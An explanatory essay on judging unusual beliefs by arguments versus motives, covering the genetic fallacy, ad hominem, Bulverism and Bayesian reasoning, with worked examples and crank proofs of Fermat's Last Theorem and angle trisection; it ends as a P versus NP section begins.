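# Judging Unusual Beliefs by Arguments or by Motives: Crank Proofs and AI Risk

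## What is being judged when people judge an unusual belief?

People can judge an unusual belief by the argument for it or by the motives of those who hold it. The argument consists of the premises and steps that its holders offer, which anyone can check without knowing who offered them. A motive is anything other than evidence that leads a person to hold or assert something, such as fear, loyalty, status, money or a need for meaning. Looking for motives is usually quicker, and critics often treat what they find as a refutation. They do this to amateurs who send mathematicians a proof of a famous conjecture, to people who warn that advanced AI systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, and to people who call such warnings nonsense.

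Logicians have had names for the supposed mistakes in this area for about a century, but they still disagree about whether some of them are mistakes. Suppose Ruth, who lives in a street of old houses, goes from door to door telling her neighbours that their tap water contains more lead than the law allows. They have drunk the water for decades and find the idea odd. Then one of them learns that Ruth earns a commission on water filters. "Well, she would say that," he tells the others, and they dismiss her warning.

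### Three verdicts

The neighbour might mean that the water is fine, that Ruth's belief about it is unjustified, or only that her saying it gives him no reason to worry. These are judgments about different things, and people often confuse them.

A claim is the statement itself, here that the lead exceeds the legal limit, as distinct from anyone's belief in it. Whether the claim is true depends on how much lead is in the water, and Ruth's commission doesn't change that. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) gives the example of a cat on a mat. If the cat is there, the belief that it is there is true, whether a priest or a convict holds it, and whether it came from eyesight, an overactive imagination or a blow to the head.

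Whether Ruth is justified depends on the basis for her belief, though philosophers differ about the details. According to reliabilism, a family of theories, a belief is justified only if it comes from a process that produces true beliefs much more often than false ones. If Ruth relied on a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, a reliabilist would call her belief unjustified. But the water may still be full of lead, since, as Klement remarks, even eight-balls are right half of the time. A justified belief can also be false, as it would be if a competent laboratory mixed up two bottles and sent Ruth somebody else's alarming result.

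Whether Ruth's word is evidence for her neighbours depends on whether she would say the same thing if the water were clean. She might be fully justified in her belief because she has an excellent laboratory report at home, yet her word is very weak evidence for people who know only that she gives the same warning on every doorstep. Klement shows that a person can treat his own belief as testimony in this way. Writing before the 2004 Olympics, he imagines feeling sure that the Games will be in Athens without remembering where he learned it. He knows that he does not form beliefs of that kind at random, so he takes his conviction as a sign that he read it somewhere reliable.

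An obvious reply to such reasoning is to offer a better explanation of why the person believes the claim. A neighbour who thinks "Ruth is careful, so she must have found something" has an argument about Ruth, and news of the commission can defeat it. On Klement's account, the neighbour has then lost one reason for believing there is lead in the water but has gained no reason for believing the water is clean.

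So "she would say that" is a sensible remark about how far to trust Ruth's word. It is only a guess about whether her belief is justified, since nobody has looked in the drawer, and it is no evidence about the water.

### Two kinds of bad reason

"She believes it for bad reasons" has a similar problem. The speaker may mean that Ruth's argument is bad because its premises are false or don't support the conclusion. Or he may mean that she believes it because of a motive unconnected with the truth. Either can be the case without the other.

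| | Ruth has nothing to gain | Ruth earns a commission on filters |
|---|---|---|
| **Good argument** | A laboratory tests water from ten kitchens and finds too much lead in eight. Ruth passes on the results. | The laboratory results are the same. Ruth paid for the tests because she hoped to sell filters. |
| **Bad argument** | Ruth points to the white crust in her kettle. It is limescale, which is no sign of lead, but she is sincere. | Ruth points to the white crust in her kettle and takes out an order form. |

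The commission doesn't change what the ten samples show, and Ruth's sincerity doesn't change anything about the kettle. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy*, an entry on a reference site about faulty reasoning, distinguishes evaluating an argument, which is a matter of logic, from evaluating an arguer, which is a matter of ethics. The quality of an argument doesn't always match the character of the person making it.

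The table simplifies, because an argument can be judged apart from its author only as far as other people can check its premises. When Ruth hands over the laboratory report, her neighbours have only her word that she filled the bottles in ten kitchens and not from a rusty pipe behind her shed, and a salesperson's word is worth checking. Fallacy Files allows for this by separating premises from reasoning. The source of a premise can matter, but anyone can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, regardless of who made the argument.

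### The names of the mistakes

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating a belief's origin as if it settled whether the belief is true. ("Genetic" here means "relating to origin.") In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Maarten Boudry credits the name to Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel, who published a logic textbook in 1934. Klement says the term probably dates from the 1920s or 1930s. Boudry's example is the public smoking ban. Nazi Germany was the first country to pass one, and the tobacco industry publicized this widely when Western governments later considered bans. But the evidence that smoking causes cancer is overwhelming and doesn't depend on anyone's ideology.

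Textbook writers disagree about whether the fallacy covers praise as well as blame, but it should. Klement imagines a politician who supports a position on gun control only because a study showed that her constituents would not elect her otherwise. It would be a fallacy to infer from this that her position is wrong. If the position instead cost her campaign contributions and she held it anyway, people might admire her courage, but it would be just as much a fallacy to infer that she is right. People with unusual beliefs often invite this second mistake when they point to what they have sacrificed.

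An ad hominem reply (Latin for "to the person") addresses the person making an argument instead of the argument itself. Logic textbooks distinguish several forms. In the abusive form, a critic rejects a view because of an unattractive quality in the person who holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of Thompson, whose plan for the wetlands "may safely be rejected" because she was arrested for hunting without a licence, though someone who hunts illegally may still have a good plan. In the circumstantial form, the critic alleges that self-interest lies behind the position. The encyclopedia's example is a factory owner's study showing that his pollution is within the law. The study may be sound even if he benefits from it. The neighbour's remark about Ruth takes this form. If he had said that Ruth drinks the tap water herself, he would have used a third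 form, tu quoque ("you too").

Not everyone accepts that these are fallacies. In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, the philosopher Hitchcock points out that for centuries "ad hominem" referred to a respectable way of arguing, from premises one's opponent had already granted. Textbook writers fixed the modern sense of a personal attack only in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. His main objection is that real people hardly ever make the textbook mistake. He describes a 2005 talk in which a Canadian climate scientist showed a slide stating that almost all criticisms of climate predictions had backers with much to lose from a change of policy. Hitchcock later suggested to him that such a remark warns people to read the critics carefully, and the scientist agreed enthusiastically.

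However, that was the scientist's second answer. When Hitchcock first asked him what the audience should conclude, without suggesting an answer, he replied that the critics had no scientific interest in the truth. It is unclear what an audience concludes from such a slide, and Hitchcock's few cases are weak evidence for a claim about how people generally argue. He and the textbook writers disagree less about the logic than his title implies. He accepts that it would be a mistake to use an allegation of bias as proof that a position is incorrect, and few textbook writers would deny that bias is a reason to examine a position more carefully.

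One of Hitchcock's own examples shows a fault that the standard list misses. In 1987 the philosopher Allan Bloom published a book that blamed rock music for a climate of promiscuity. A reviewer in *Rolling Stone* called the attack inane, then speculated about Bloom's sexual frustrations. Hitchcock finds no fallacy here, because the speculation comes after the dismissal and does not support it. C. S. Lewis would have said that this order is the fault. In a 1941 essay, which he later expanded, he named it Bulverism, after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver. Brenton Dickieson retells the story in A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017). Ezekiel hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh, you say that because you are a man," and the boy sees how to succeed: "Assume that your opponent is wrong, and then explain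 his error."

A Bulverist assumes that a claim is false and, instead of refuting it, explains why someone believes it. His explanation may be quite accurate. Bulverism is harder to spot than a plain genetic fallacy because the Bulverist never infers from the motive that the claim is false, so there is no bad inference to notice. Lewis thought that the cure was to check whether a claim is false before explaining why someone believes it. If a man says that he has a large bank balance, the way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to go through his accounts. If the sums are wrong, it may then be interesting to ask what wish led him astray.

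Lewis also saw that either side can use this tactic. The Bulverist, he wrote, tries to show that the other man has only causes for his belief while his own side has reasons. Ruth can do this too. The neighbour who dismissed her is about to sell his house, so she can say that this is why he calls the water fine. People on the street now have a motive to suspect in each of them, but nobody has tested the water.

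### Discovery and justification

The idea of a genetic fallacy depends on a distinction between how somebody arrives at an idea and what supports it. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named these the context of discovery and the context of justification in 1938. Aufrecht (2010) explains in *Values in Science* that Reichenbach wanted to separate the actual development of scientific theories from their rational reconstruction, the tidied version in which each step supports the next. A scientist may stumble on a result while studying something else. According to Science-Education-Research's *A topic in research methodology*, when she offers it as public knowledge, only the logical argument for it counts, not the moment of insight.

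The usual example is August Kekulé, the nineteenth-century chemist who claimed that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are a poor guide to the structure of molecules, but nobody believes in the ring because of Kekulé's dream. In *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and one of the best-known people warning of catastrophe from AI, observes that it would make no difference now if the idea had come from random computer images or a fraudulent spiritualist, because experiments have settled the structure.

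The "now" matters because on the morning after the dream there were no such experiments. A colleague who heard only about the snake would have had little reason to believe in the ring, though perhaps enough to test it. Yudkowsky distinguishes the original cause of a belief from its current justification, which is the sum of all the support and counter-support known so far. If Ruth got her idea from a filter company's leaflet and afterwards had ten kitchens tested, the leaflet is only the original cause of her belief. But if she still has nothing else, the leaflet is also her justification, and a critic can fairly ask where she got the idea.

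Boudry agrees that if a person has the proof that there is no largest prime number, it doesn't matter whether they learned it drunk, from a Nazi teacher, with a bet riding on the answer. But people have no such proof for most of what they believe, and he goes further than most in concluding that there is no principled line between the reasons for a belief and its causes. That seems too strong, because Ruth's ten samples and her commission are still different things even when a neighbour has to weigh both. Boudry does show that the origin of a belief matters gradually less as independent evidence accumulates, so deciding how much weight to give it calls for numbers.

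### Putting numbers on it

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising the probability of a claim after seeing new evidence. It starts from a prior, the probability a person gives the claim before considering that evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in ten streets as old as Ruth's has too much lead in its water. The prior is then 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, meaning one street with too much lead for every nine without.

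The evidence enters through its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In odds form, the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a neighbour buys a cheap testing kit that gives a positive result in 80 percent of streets with lead and 10 percent of streets without, and his result is positive. The likelihood ratio is 80 / 10 = 8, so the odds go from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of 8 / (8 + 9), or about 47 percent. Counting streets gives the same answer. Of a thousand such streets, 80 of the 100 with lead test positive, as do 90 of the 900 without, so 80 of the 170 streets that test positive have lead, or about 47 percent. A positive result from a second kit of the same quality, with errors independent of the first kit's, would multiply the odds by 8 again,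 to 64:9, or about 88 percent.

Evidence counts in favour of a claim if its likelihood ratio is above 1 and against it if the ratio is below 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, the evidence supports neither side, however dramatic it sounds. The last of the three verdicts, the value of Ruth's word, is also a likelihood ratio. Suppose she canvasses the whole town, never tests before she knocks, and gives her warning in 90 percent of the streets with lead and 90 percent of the streets without. The ratio is 90 / 90, or 1, so a neighbour who put the chance of lead at 10 percent before her visit should still put it at 10 percent afterwards.

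## Does it count against a claim that people believe it for bad reasons?

Ruth's warning leaves the neighbour's estimate at 10 percent, where it stood before she knocked. He usually has no reason to go lower, even if the only person who says there is lead in the water is a filter seller pointing at her kettle. There are exceptions, and one of them is common enough to matter.

### A quarrel about conservatives

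Yudkowsky defended the usual answer in 2011 in Cato Unbound, an online magazine where one writer publishes an essay and several others respond. The science writer Michael Shermer opened the exchange with *Liberty and Science*, arguing that people reach their political beliefs through moral feeling and find reasons for them afterwards. He also described his dispute with the psychologist John Jost, whose paper with several colleagues had linked political conservatism to the need to manage uncertainty and fear. Shermer had complained in a book that such researchers study conservatism as doctors study cancer, in order to cure it. Jost reviewed the book in the journal *Science* and accused Shermer of "essentially ad hominem forms of attack" on findings he disliked.

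Each man was now using the other's politics to explain his position. To show how easy this is, Shermer wrote a matching diagnosis of liberals, in which they lacked a moral compass and had a "pathological fear of clarity." Ronald Bailey, a science columnist on the panel, agreed that Jost's work was biased, but added that Jost would expect him to say so. Bailey also described a conference where the psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked about a thousand colleagues to indicate their politics by raising their hands. Haidt estimated that 80 percent were liberals and counted three conservatives. This imbalance gives outsiders a reason to examine closely how psychologists study conservatives, but it doesn't change what Jost's data show.

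In *Reversed Stupidity is Not Intelligence*, Yudkowsky partly agreed with both men. He found it plausible that Jost was right about what draws many people to the Republican Party, and also that the researchers had set out to treat Republicanism as a disease. But he thought neither point was evidence of what a particular regulation would do to the economy.

Yudkowsky's argument has two parts. First, he challenges critics who claim to understand a group's flaws to show it by refuting what the group says. In his view, explaining that nanotechnologists are immature utopians does no good unless the critic can point to a wrong equation in *Nanosystems*, a technical book on molecular machinery.

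It is fair to expect technical knowledge from someone who claims to have refuted the case for nanotechnology, but a person can correctly identify why others believe in it without that knowledge. For example, a man may see that his brother-in-law invested in a gold mine out of envy, even if he can't read a geological survey and has no idea whether the mine contains gold.

Many embarrassing people believe in flying saucers. Yudkowsky says that this is evidence against aliens only if aliens would suppress flying-saucer cults, making such cults rarer if aliens existed. Few people who laugh at the cults have this in mind. Suppose, with invented figures, that these cults arise on 90 percent of planets like ours, whether or not there are aliens. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the cults are not evidence either way. If aliens suppressed the cults, so that they arose on only 45 percent of planets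 when aliens existed, the ratio would be 45 / 90, or 0.5. Someone who had put the chance of aliens at 10 percent should then lower it to about 5 percent on learning that such a cult exists here.

Yudkowsky also suggests why people make this mistake so easily. Embarrassing believers lower a belief's prestige, because anyone who publicly agrees with them becomes associated with them. People feel uncomfortable about that and mistake the discomfort for a judgment that the belief is false. He offers no data for this, but it fits his other example. He thinks most people who say they believe in "quantum physics" may do so for terrible reasons, but nobody concludes from this that the physicists are wrong, because physicists have enough prestige of their own.

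People can still distrust the cultists. When Econlib (2011) quoted the sentence about saucers, reader William Barghest commented that large numbers of cultists are a reason to doubt reports of sightings, since the witnesses are probably cultists. Another reader, Evan, replied that this was a separate matter. If an astronomer found signs of life on a planet orbiting Tau Ceti, the fact that UFO cultists are nuts would be no argument against her.

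### Why the probability falls, and where it stops

Barghest's remark is close to a longer reply that the blogger Scott Alexander had posted the day before, on 28 September 2011, titled "Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information." LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality, lists the post on its index page *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*. Alexander agreed that nobody should dismiss an idea because a few of its supporters are stupid, but he thought Yudkowsky had overstated the point.

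People are likely to assert some claims whether or not they are true, because the claims help them compete for status, test group membership or suit some human bias. Alexander calls these "popular claims." They are often impossible to recognize in advance. Someone who knew nothing of modern society probably wouldn't predict that many people would try to cure diseases with chemicals diluted thousands of times. Studying motives is useful here because the only way to identify such a claim is to look at who asserts it and why.

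Alexander imagines two respected archaeologists, both Mormons, who publish papers on the same day. One claims to have evidence that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, the other that Zulus descend from Australian Aborigines. The claims sound about equally crazy, but Alexander would pay much more attention to the paper on the Zulus. Mormons have a religious reason to believe in the Israelite connection, so a Mormon archaeologist might find evidence for it in almost anything. Nobody has a reason to connect Zulus with Australia, so the other archaeologist must have come across something new.

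Then Alexander learns that a large community of Mormons reads its scripture as saying that the Zulus came from Australia. He now suspects that the Zulu paper has the same origin as the other paper, and he loses interest in reading it.

In an example with invented numbers, a reader gives the Australian connection a probability of 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99, before the paper appears. He thinks a respected archaeologist would be ten times as likely to announce such a connection if it were real. Her announcement raises the odds to 10 to 99, a probability of 10/109, or about 9 percent. When he hears about the community, he realizes that she would have made the announcement whether or not the connection was real. The likelihood ratio was really 1, so he should return to odds of 1 to 99, or 1 percent.

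He should not go below 1 percent. The news about the community cancels the evidence he thought he had, but it isn't evidence about where the Zulus came from. A reader who had known about the community all along would have stayed at 1 percent, and the order in which two people hear the same facts shouldn't leave them with different beliefs. Anyone who ends up at half a percent has used the motive twice, first to cancel her word and then as evidence against what she said.

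If the motive explains only part of her confidence, the probability falls less far. Suppose she would still be twice as likely to make the announcement if it were true as if it were false. The odds are then 2:99, and the probability is about 2 percent. These calculations count only her word as evidence. If her paper presents bones or genetic data that other archaeologists can examine, they can judge those too.

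Learning of the motive does lower the probability from 9 percent to 1 percent, which may be why exposing a motive feels so much like refuting a claim. People rarely remember how likely they thought the claim was before they heard anyone make it, so they notice only that they took it fairly seriously and now don't. Knowing the motive is also useful later, because the next archaeologist from that community who announces an Australian connection should hardly change their estimate.

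### People who are reliably wrong

A person's assertion makes a claim less probable only if he is less likely to assert it when it is true than when it is false. Yudkowsky imagines a friend who gives the wrong answer to 99 percent of yes-or-no controversies. If this friend says yes to 1 percent of true claims and 99 percent of false ones, his yes has a likelihood ratio of 1/99, and a claim that started at 50 percent drops to 1 percent. Anyone who knew him could get 99 percent of these controversies right by reversing his answers.

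But an ordinary fool who guesses is right about half of the time, like the eight-ball. To be wrong 99 percent of the time, the friend would have to collect reliable evidence, interpret it correctly and then say the opposite. Yudkowsky observes that this would require superintelligence.

A liar's statement can be evidence against what he says if he knows the truth and wants to conceal it. If a double agent always names the wrong beach for an invasion, his former employers can rule out the beach he names once they have found him out. But most people with a motive to mislead favor a particular conclusion whether or not it is true. A landlord who wants to keep his tenants will call the water clean whether his laboratory report is good or bad. His assurance is worthless as evidence that the water is clean, but it isn't evidence of lead either, because he would have said the same about clean water.

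A poor record doesn't show that a person's belief in a claim makes it less likely to be true. Suppose a man picks claims at random from a pile in which only one in a hundred is true, and believes whatever he picks. He will be wrong 99 percent of the time, yet each claim he picks has a 1 percent chance of being true, the same as the claims he left in the pile. A critic who always says the opposite will be right 99 percent of the time, but he would be right just as often if he rejected every claim in the pile without listening to the man.

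Mike Rulle, a third reader who commented on Econlib, had long disbelieved that global warming was serious because the people who warned of it seemed like kooks. He accepted that this alone made their views unrelated to the truth, so he could ignore them. But they also seemed to him to favour redistributing income and subsidizing research, and to shout down anyone who disagreed. From this he concluded that their research was "inversely correlated" with the truth. Such motives might lead people to announce warming whether or not it was happening. They would count against warming only if they made people less likely to announce it when it was happening than when it wasn't, and Rulle gives no reason to think so.

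### When a long search finds nothing

A much more ordinary reason for a claim to fall below its prior is that many able people have long wanted to establish it and have searched hard for good arguments, but have found only weak ones. If the claim were true, one of them would probably have found a better one by now.

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 20 percent. If it is true, a search for a good argument has a 40 percent chance of failing, since the truth can be hard to establish. If it is false, the chance of failure is 95 percent rather than 100, because people sometimes find impressive arguments for false claims. Of a thousand such claims, 200 are true, and the search fails for 80 of them. The other 800 are false, and the search fails for 760. So after a failed search, the probability that the claim is true is 80 / 840, or about 9.5 percent.

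Finding a good argument would have raised the probability to 120 / 160, or 75 percent, because the search finds one for 120 of the true claims and 40 of the false ones. Since finding a good argument would have raised the probability, failing to find one has to lower it, by an amount that depends on the search.

| The search for a good argument | Chance of finding none if the claim is true | Chance of finding none if it is false | Probability after finding none (prior 20 percent) |
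|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has looked | 100 percent | 100 percent | 20 percent |
| A few people looked briefly | 90 percent | 98 percent | about 19 percent |
| Many able people looked for a long time | 40 percent | 95 percent | about 9.5 percent |
| They looked where a good argument would almost certainly turn up | 5 percent | 95 percent | about 1 percent |

This is consistent with what Yudkowsky says about the saucers. Foolish believers are no evidence against a claim, but a lack of any good argument for it can be, even if every believer is wise and sincere. The two are easy to confuse because they often occur together. If thousands of enthusiasts spend decades trying to photograph flying saucers and get only blurred pictures, that counts against saucers visiting the Earth. It hardly counts against life near Tau Ceti, which they couldn't have photographed even if it existed.

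Ruth's commission makes her word worthless as evidence, but it also gives her every reason to look for proof. If she has sold filters in the town for twenty years, could have had the water tested at any time and still has no evidence but her kettle, her neighbours may reasonably begin to think that the water is clean. They would have no such reason if a disinterested resident mentioned his kettle in passing, since he would probably never have thought of a test.

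However, this reasoning works only if the neighbours know that the kettle is the best evidence she has. She may have tested the water last year and left the report in a drawer because she finds that people respond better to kettles.

### Damned by faint praise

People make a small version of this inference every day. In an example from New Hampshire Public Radio (2013), a friend asks a woman how her blind date went, and she says only that the man was punctual. Punctuality is a good quality, but the friend concludes that the date did not go well.

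Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, tested the effect on 95 students at Cardiff University. Each student read a fictional application from a schoolboy named James Driver and rated, from 0 to 100, whether Newcastle University should accept him to study mathematics. Each then read a reference and rated him again. In one version, the teacher who had taught James mathematics for his last two years at school wrote only that he was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart." In another, the same words came from a personal tutor who met James once a term. In the third, the teacher first said that James had a sharp and critical mathematical mind, and the students rated him before reading about his punctuality as well as after.

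When the teacher mentioned only James's punctuality and smartness, the students lowered their ratings by a few points on average. They raised their ratings when the teacher made the same remark after praising James's mathematics. The remark had no reliable effect when it came from the tutor.

Harris and colleagues explain the result by comparing a reference to a railway timetable. Timetables list every stop, so if the one for the train from Cardiff to London doesn't list Oxford, a passenger can be confident the train won't stop there. They call this completeness epistemic closure, and it comes in degrees. Someone who has searched the whole house for a red sock can be surer that it is lost than someone who has looked only in the drawer and the washing machine.

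A teacher's reference is nearly complete in this sense. He knows whether James is good at mathematics and would want to say so if he could. The tutor may simply not know. What matters is the probability that the referee says nothing about James's ability, and the omission counts against James whenever

P(no mention | James is good at mathematics) < P(no mention | James is not good at mathematics)

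The likelihood ratio is again below 1. The praise for punctuality does no harm in itself, so it helped James a little once the teacher had dealt with the mathematics.

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, describe the inference as an implicit argument from ignorance, that is, from the absence of evidence. Logicians have often listed such arguments as fallacies, and some are terrible, such as the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. But a doctor who calls a drug safe because researchers have found no side effects is also arguing from an absence of evidence, and her argument is good if the researchers looked for them.

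The Cardiff experiment gives stronger evidence for the effect than for its explanation. The difference between the teacher and the tutor was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which is the more lenient kind. The researchers also asked the students how likely the referee would be to leave out James's ability if he had it and if he didn't. Of the 62 students who read only the weak reference and answered, 58 gave figures that implied a fall in the ratings, and none of the other four lowered theirs. But the 58 included nearly all the tutor's readers, whose ratings hardly moved on average. The ratings that Bayes' rule predicted from the students' figures correlated moderately with their actual ratings (0.43).

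In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) used a larger experiment to examine more directly what people expect of the speaker. They invented a game called the Stick Contest. Five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, are hidden from a judge, who has to decide whether their average length is more or less than 5 inches. Two contestants can see the sticks, and each may show the judge one. One contestant earns a reward if the judge decides on "longer," the other if the judge decides on "shorter."

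Suppose the contestant who wants "longer" holds up a 6-inch stick. If she picked it at random and all lengths are equally common, the other four should average 5 inches, so the average of all five is 5.2 and the judge should lean slightly towards "longer." But if she chose her longest stick, the other four are all shorter than 6 inches and should average about 3.5. The average of all five is then about 4, and the judge should lean towards "shorter." The same true evidence supports opposite conclusions depending on how she chose it.

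Barnett and colleagues had 723 people play both contestant and judge. They first asked the players which sticks a contestant would show, then had them judge. About two thirds expected a contestant to begin with her strongest stick. When these people saw a weak one, they moved away from the conclusion it favoured, averaging 34.7 on a scale where 50 meant undecided. The others, who expected her to begin with a weaker stick, averaged 50.1.

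The researchers didn't control what people expected, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much effort they made. Their model also fitted the answers only slightly better than a rival account, in which people mark down any case that falls below a minimum standard. The game is much simpler than a real dispute, because everyone in it knows what each contestant wants and how long a stick can be, whereas nobody can say in advance how good the best argument for a political opinion might be.

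### Weak arguments from clever friends

The economist Bryan Caplan applies the same reasoning to real disputes. On Econlib in 2019, he argued that people should become less confident of a claim when someone defends it with a weaker argument than they expected. He thinks this matters most when the advocate is brilliant. One of the smartest people he knows regularly sends him links on Twitter in support of "social justice," and Caplan finds them so unconvincing that he now thinks less of the movement. He reasons that if even this man cannot defend it, there is probably no good case for it.

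Caplan accepts that a brilliant person's belief is some evidence for a claim, so the poor arguments have to outweigh it. He would also draw a conclusion if his friend stopped sending links, since the friend might have run out of evidence. Both sides therefore have a reason to keep arguing forever, and Caplan notes that they usually do. But a reader, Andre, pointed out in the comments that people also stop arguing because their position hurts them socially, even when they are correct.

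Another reader, Kevin Jackson, found the whole rule perverse. If Caplan expects more of brilliant people, he argued, they will be the worst at persuading him, and a complete idiot could forward the same link with better results. This is less absurd than Jackson makes it sound. The link's contents would be the same whoever sent it, but only the brilliant friend's choice of it could suggest that nothing better exists, just as only the teacher's silence counted against James.

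Still, his choice suggests this only if he was trying to send the best argument there is. Peter Gerdes, in a comment, says he thinks people almost never do that. He thinks they post on social media mainly to signal which side they are on. His example is abortion, whose defenders, he says, repeat arguments he finds easy to dismiss and never mention the ones he considers really good. If he is right, Caplan's friend probably sent whichever argument was at hand, and its weakness is little evidence that the other arguments are weak.

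Gerdes also corrects the rule itself. A new study supporting a claim can raise the claim's probability even if it is weaker than such studies usually are, because the reader wasn't sure there would be another study at all. Whether the probability rises depends on the likelihood ratio, and the reader's disappointment is only a rough guide to that.

Caplan's inference is therefore valid, but it needs more work than he puts into it. Anyone who counts the weakness of a movement's arguments against its claims has to look for its strongest arguments, which are unlikely to be found on Twitter. A reader named Mark Z warned that people may instead seek out their silliest opponents, perhaps without noticing, and take comfort from how silly they are.

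Ruth's neighbour can avoid this by asking her whether she has better evidence than the kettle. If she produces a laboratory report, he should read it. If all she can offer is another kettle, her lack of better evidence is some evidence against her claim about the water.

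## What do failed proofs of famous conjectures show?

Nobody has tested the water on Ruth's street, so nobody can say whether her neighbours did well to ignore her. In mathematics, the answer is sometimes known. For more than a century, strangers have sent mathematicians worthless proofs of famous statements, and mathematicians have established whether some of those statements are true. Amateurs who claimed to have proved Fermat's Last Theorem were right that the theorem is true, while those who claimed to have trisected the angle with compass and straightedge were wrong that it can be done. Some people now claim to have proved that P equals NP and others that it doesn't, and nobody knows which group has the right answer.

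### Fermat's Last Theorem

A square number can be the sum of two other squares, as in 3² + 4² = 5². In the 1630s the French mathematician Pierre de Fermat claimed that this never happens with cubes or any higher power. In other words, the equation

xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ

has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Fermat wrote that he had a marvellous proof but that the margin of his page was too narrow to contain it. No such proof has ever turned up.

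Paul Wolfskehl, a German amateur mathematician, left 100,000 marks in his will for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Göttingen Academy of Sciences announced the prize in 1908, when it was worth about a million pounds in today's money, according to MacTutor's *27th June*. The academy received 621 attempts in the first year. Thomas Hales's *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) quotes an estimate that more than a thousand false proofs appeared in print between 1908 and 1912.

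*Fermat History* recounts that the mathematician Felix Klein was disgusted by this heap of nonsense from engineers, schoolteachers, clergymen and a banker. Many of them evidently wanted the money. Walther Lietzmann, a schoolteacher in Göttingen, noticed that fewer letters came after inflation destroyed most of the fund's value. The prize also attracted professionals. Philipp Furtwängler, a distinguished number theorist, admitted in a footnote to a 1910 paper that the prize had made him publish before he was satisfied with his results. A critic who rejected work on the theorem because its author wanted the money would have had to reject Furtwängler's paper too.

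Edmund Landau, who handled the letters at Göttingen, had a reply printed with blanks for the page and line of the first mistake, and he gave the manuscripts to students to find the mistake and fill in the blanks. In the reply he told the sender that the mistake invalidated the proof, but he did not call the theorem false, since he had no grounds for doing so.

The theorem was true. The English mathematician Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but a referee's questions exposed a gap in it. Wiles repaired the gap with his former student Richard Taylor, and the proof appeared in 1995. The proof starts by supposing that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has a solution. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey had suggested using these numbers to construct the curve y² = x(x − aⁿ)(x + bⁿ), and Ken Ribet had proved that such a curve would lack a property called modularity. Wiles proved that every curve of the relevant kind has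 this property, so neither the curve nor the solution can exist.

Wiles's motives would not have distinguished him from a crank, a person who persistently claims to have solved a famous problem and does not accept correction. Singh reports in *The Wolfskehl Prize* that Wiles heard of Fermat's Last Theorem and the prize for proving it when he was ten, became obsessed with finding a proof, and made the crucial breakthroughs during eight years of secret work. He collected the prize, by then worth about 75,000 German marks, in 1997.

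In Microsoft's *Every discipline has its crackpots* (2006), a programmer recalls that a mathematics department displayed "interesting letters" on its bulletin board, including one with a supposed proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by music theory. The letter writer converted 3² + 4² = 5² into musical notation, transposed it into another key and declared the proof complete. His conclusion was true, as Wiles's proof shows, even though his own argument failed.

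### Trisecting an angle

Greek geometers knew how to cut any angle in half with a compass and an unmarked straightedge. They also wanted a way to cut any angle into three equal parts with the same tools. In 1837 the French mathematician Pierre Wantzel proved that no such method exists.

A person who starts with a line of length 1 and uses only these tools can construct a length only if it results from adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. Trisecting an angle of 60 degrees would produce an angle of 20 degrees, and with it a length equal to the cosine of 20 degrees. Let x be twice that cosine. The standard formula cos 3θ = 4cos³θ − 3cos θ then gives

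x³ − 3x − 1 = 0

No fraction solves this equation, so it doesn't break down into simpler ones. The simplest equation for a length built from square roots has degree 1, 2, 4, 8 or some higher power of 2, because each new square root can at most double the degree. This equation has degree 3, so nobody can construct x, or trisect a 60-degree angle, with these tools. Some other angles, such as a right angle, are easy to trisect, but a general method would have to work for 60 degrees as well.

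People kept trying to trisect angles anyway. *Fermat History* describes a 1911 lecture in which Oskar Perron, who had examined many amateur proofs of Fermat's theorem, complained that the people still working on trisection usually couldn't explain the problem. The American mathematician Underwood Dudley published a collection of trisectors' constructions, *A Budget of Trisections*, in 1987. The typical trisector he describes is an older man who heard about the problem in a school geometry class and returned to it after he retired. When someone tells him that trisection is impossible, he thinks they mean that nobody has managed it yet.

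Someone who believes he can trisect any angle may have what looks like good evidence. He can halve an angle repeatedly and add together a quarter of it, a sixteenth, a sixty-fourth and a 256th. For 60 degrees this comes to 15 + 3.75 + 0.94 + 0.23, or about 19.92 degrees. If he measures his drawing with a school protractor, he will read 20 degrees, which is a third of 60.

A mathematician who receives a method for trisecting any angle with straightedge and compass knows before reading it that it contains a mistake, because Wantzel proved that no such method exists. Landau's students had to look for the mistake in each attempted proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because for all they knew the theorem was true. The difference comes entirely from Wantzel's proof, since the senders were often much the same sort of people. Without that proof, a thousand failed trisections would not have shown that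 trisection was impossible.

### P versus NP

Suppose a delivery firm wants to know whether a van can visit 30 towns and return home within 1,000 kilometres. A clerk can check a proposed route by adding up 30 distances. Finding one that is short enough seems much harder, since there are about 4 × 10³⁰ possible routes and nobody knows a method that is always much better than a long search.

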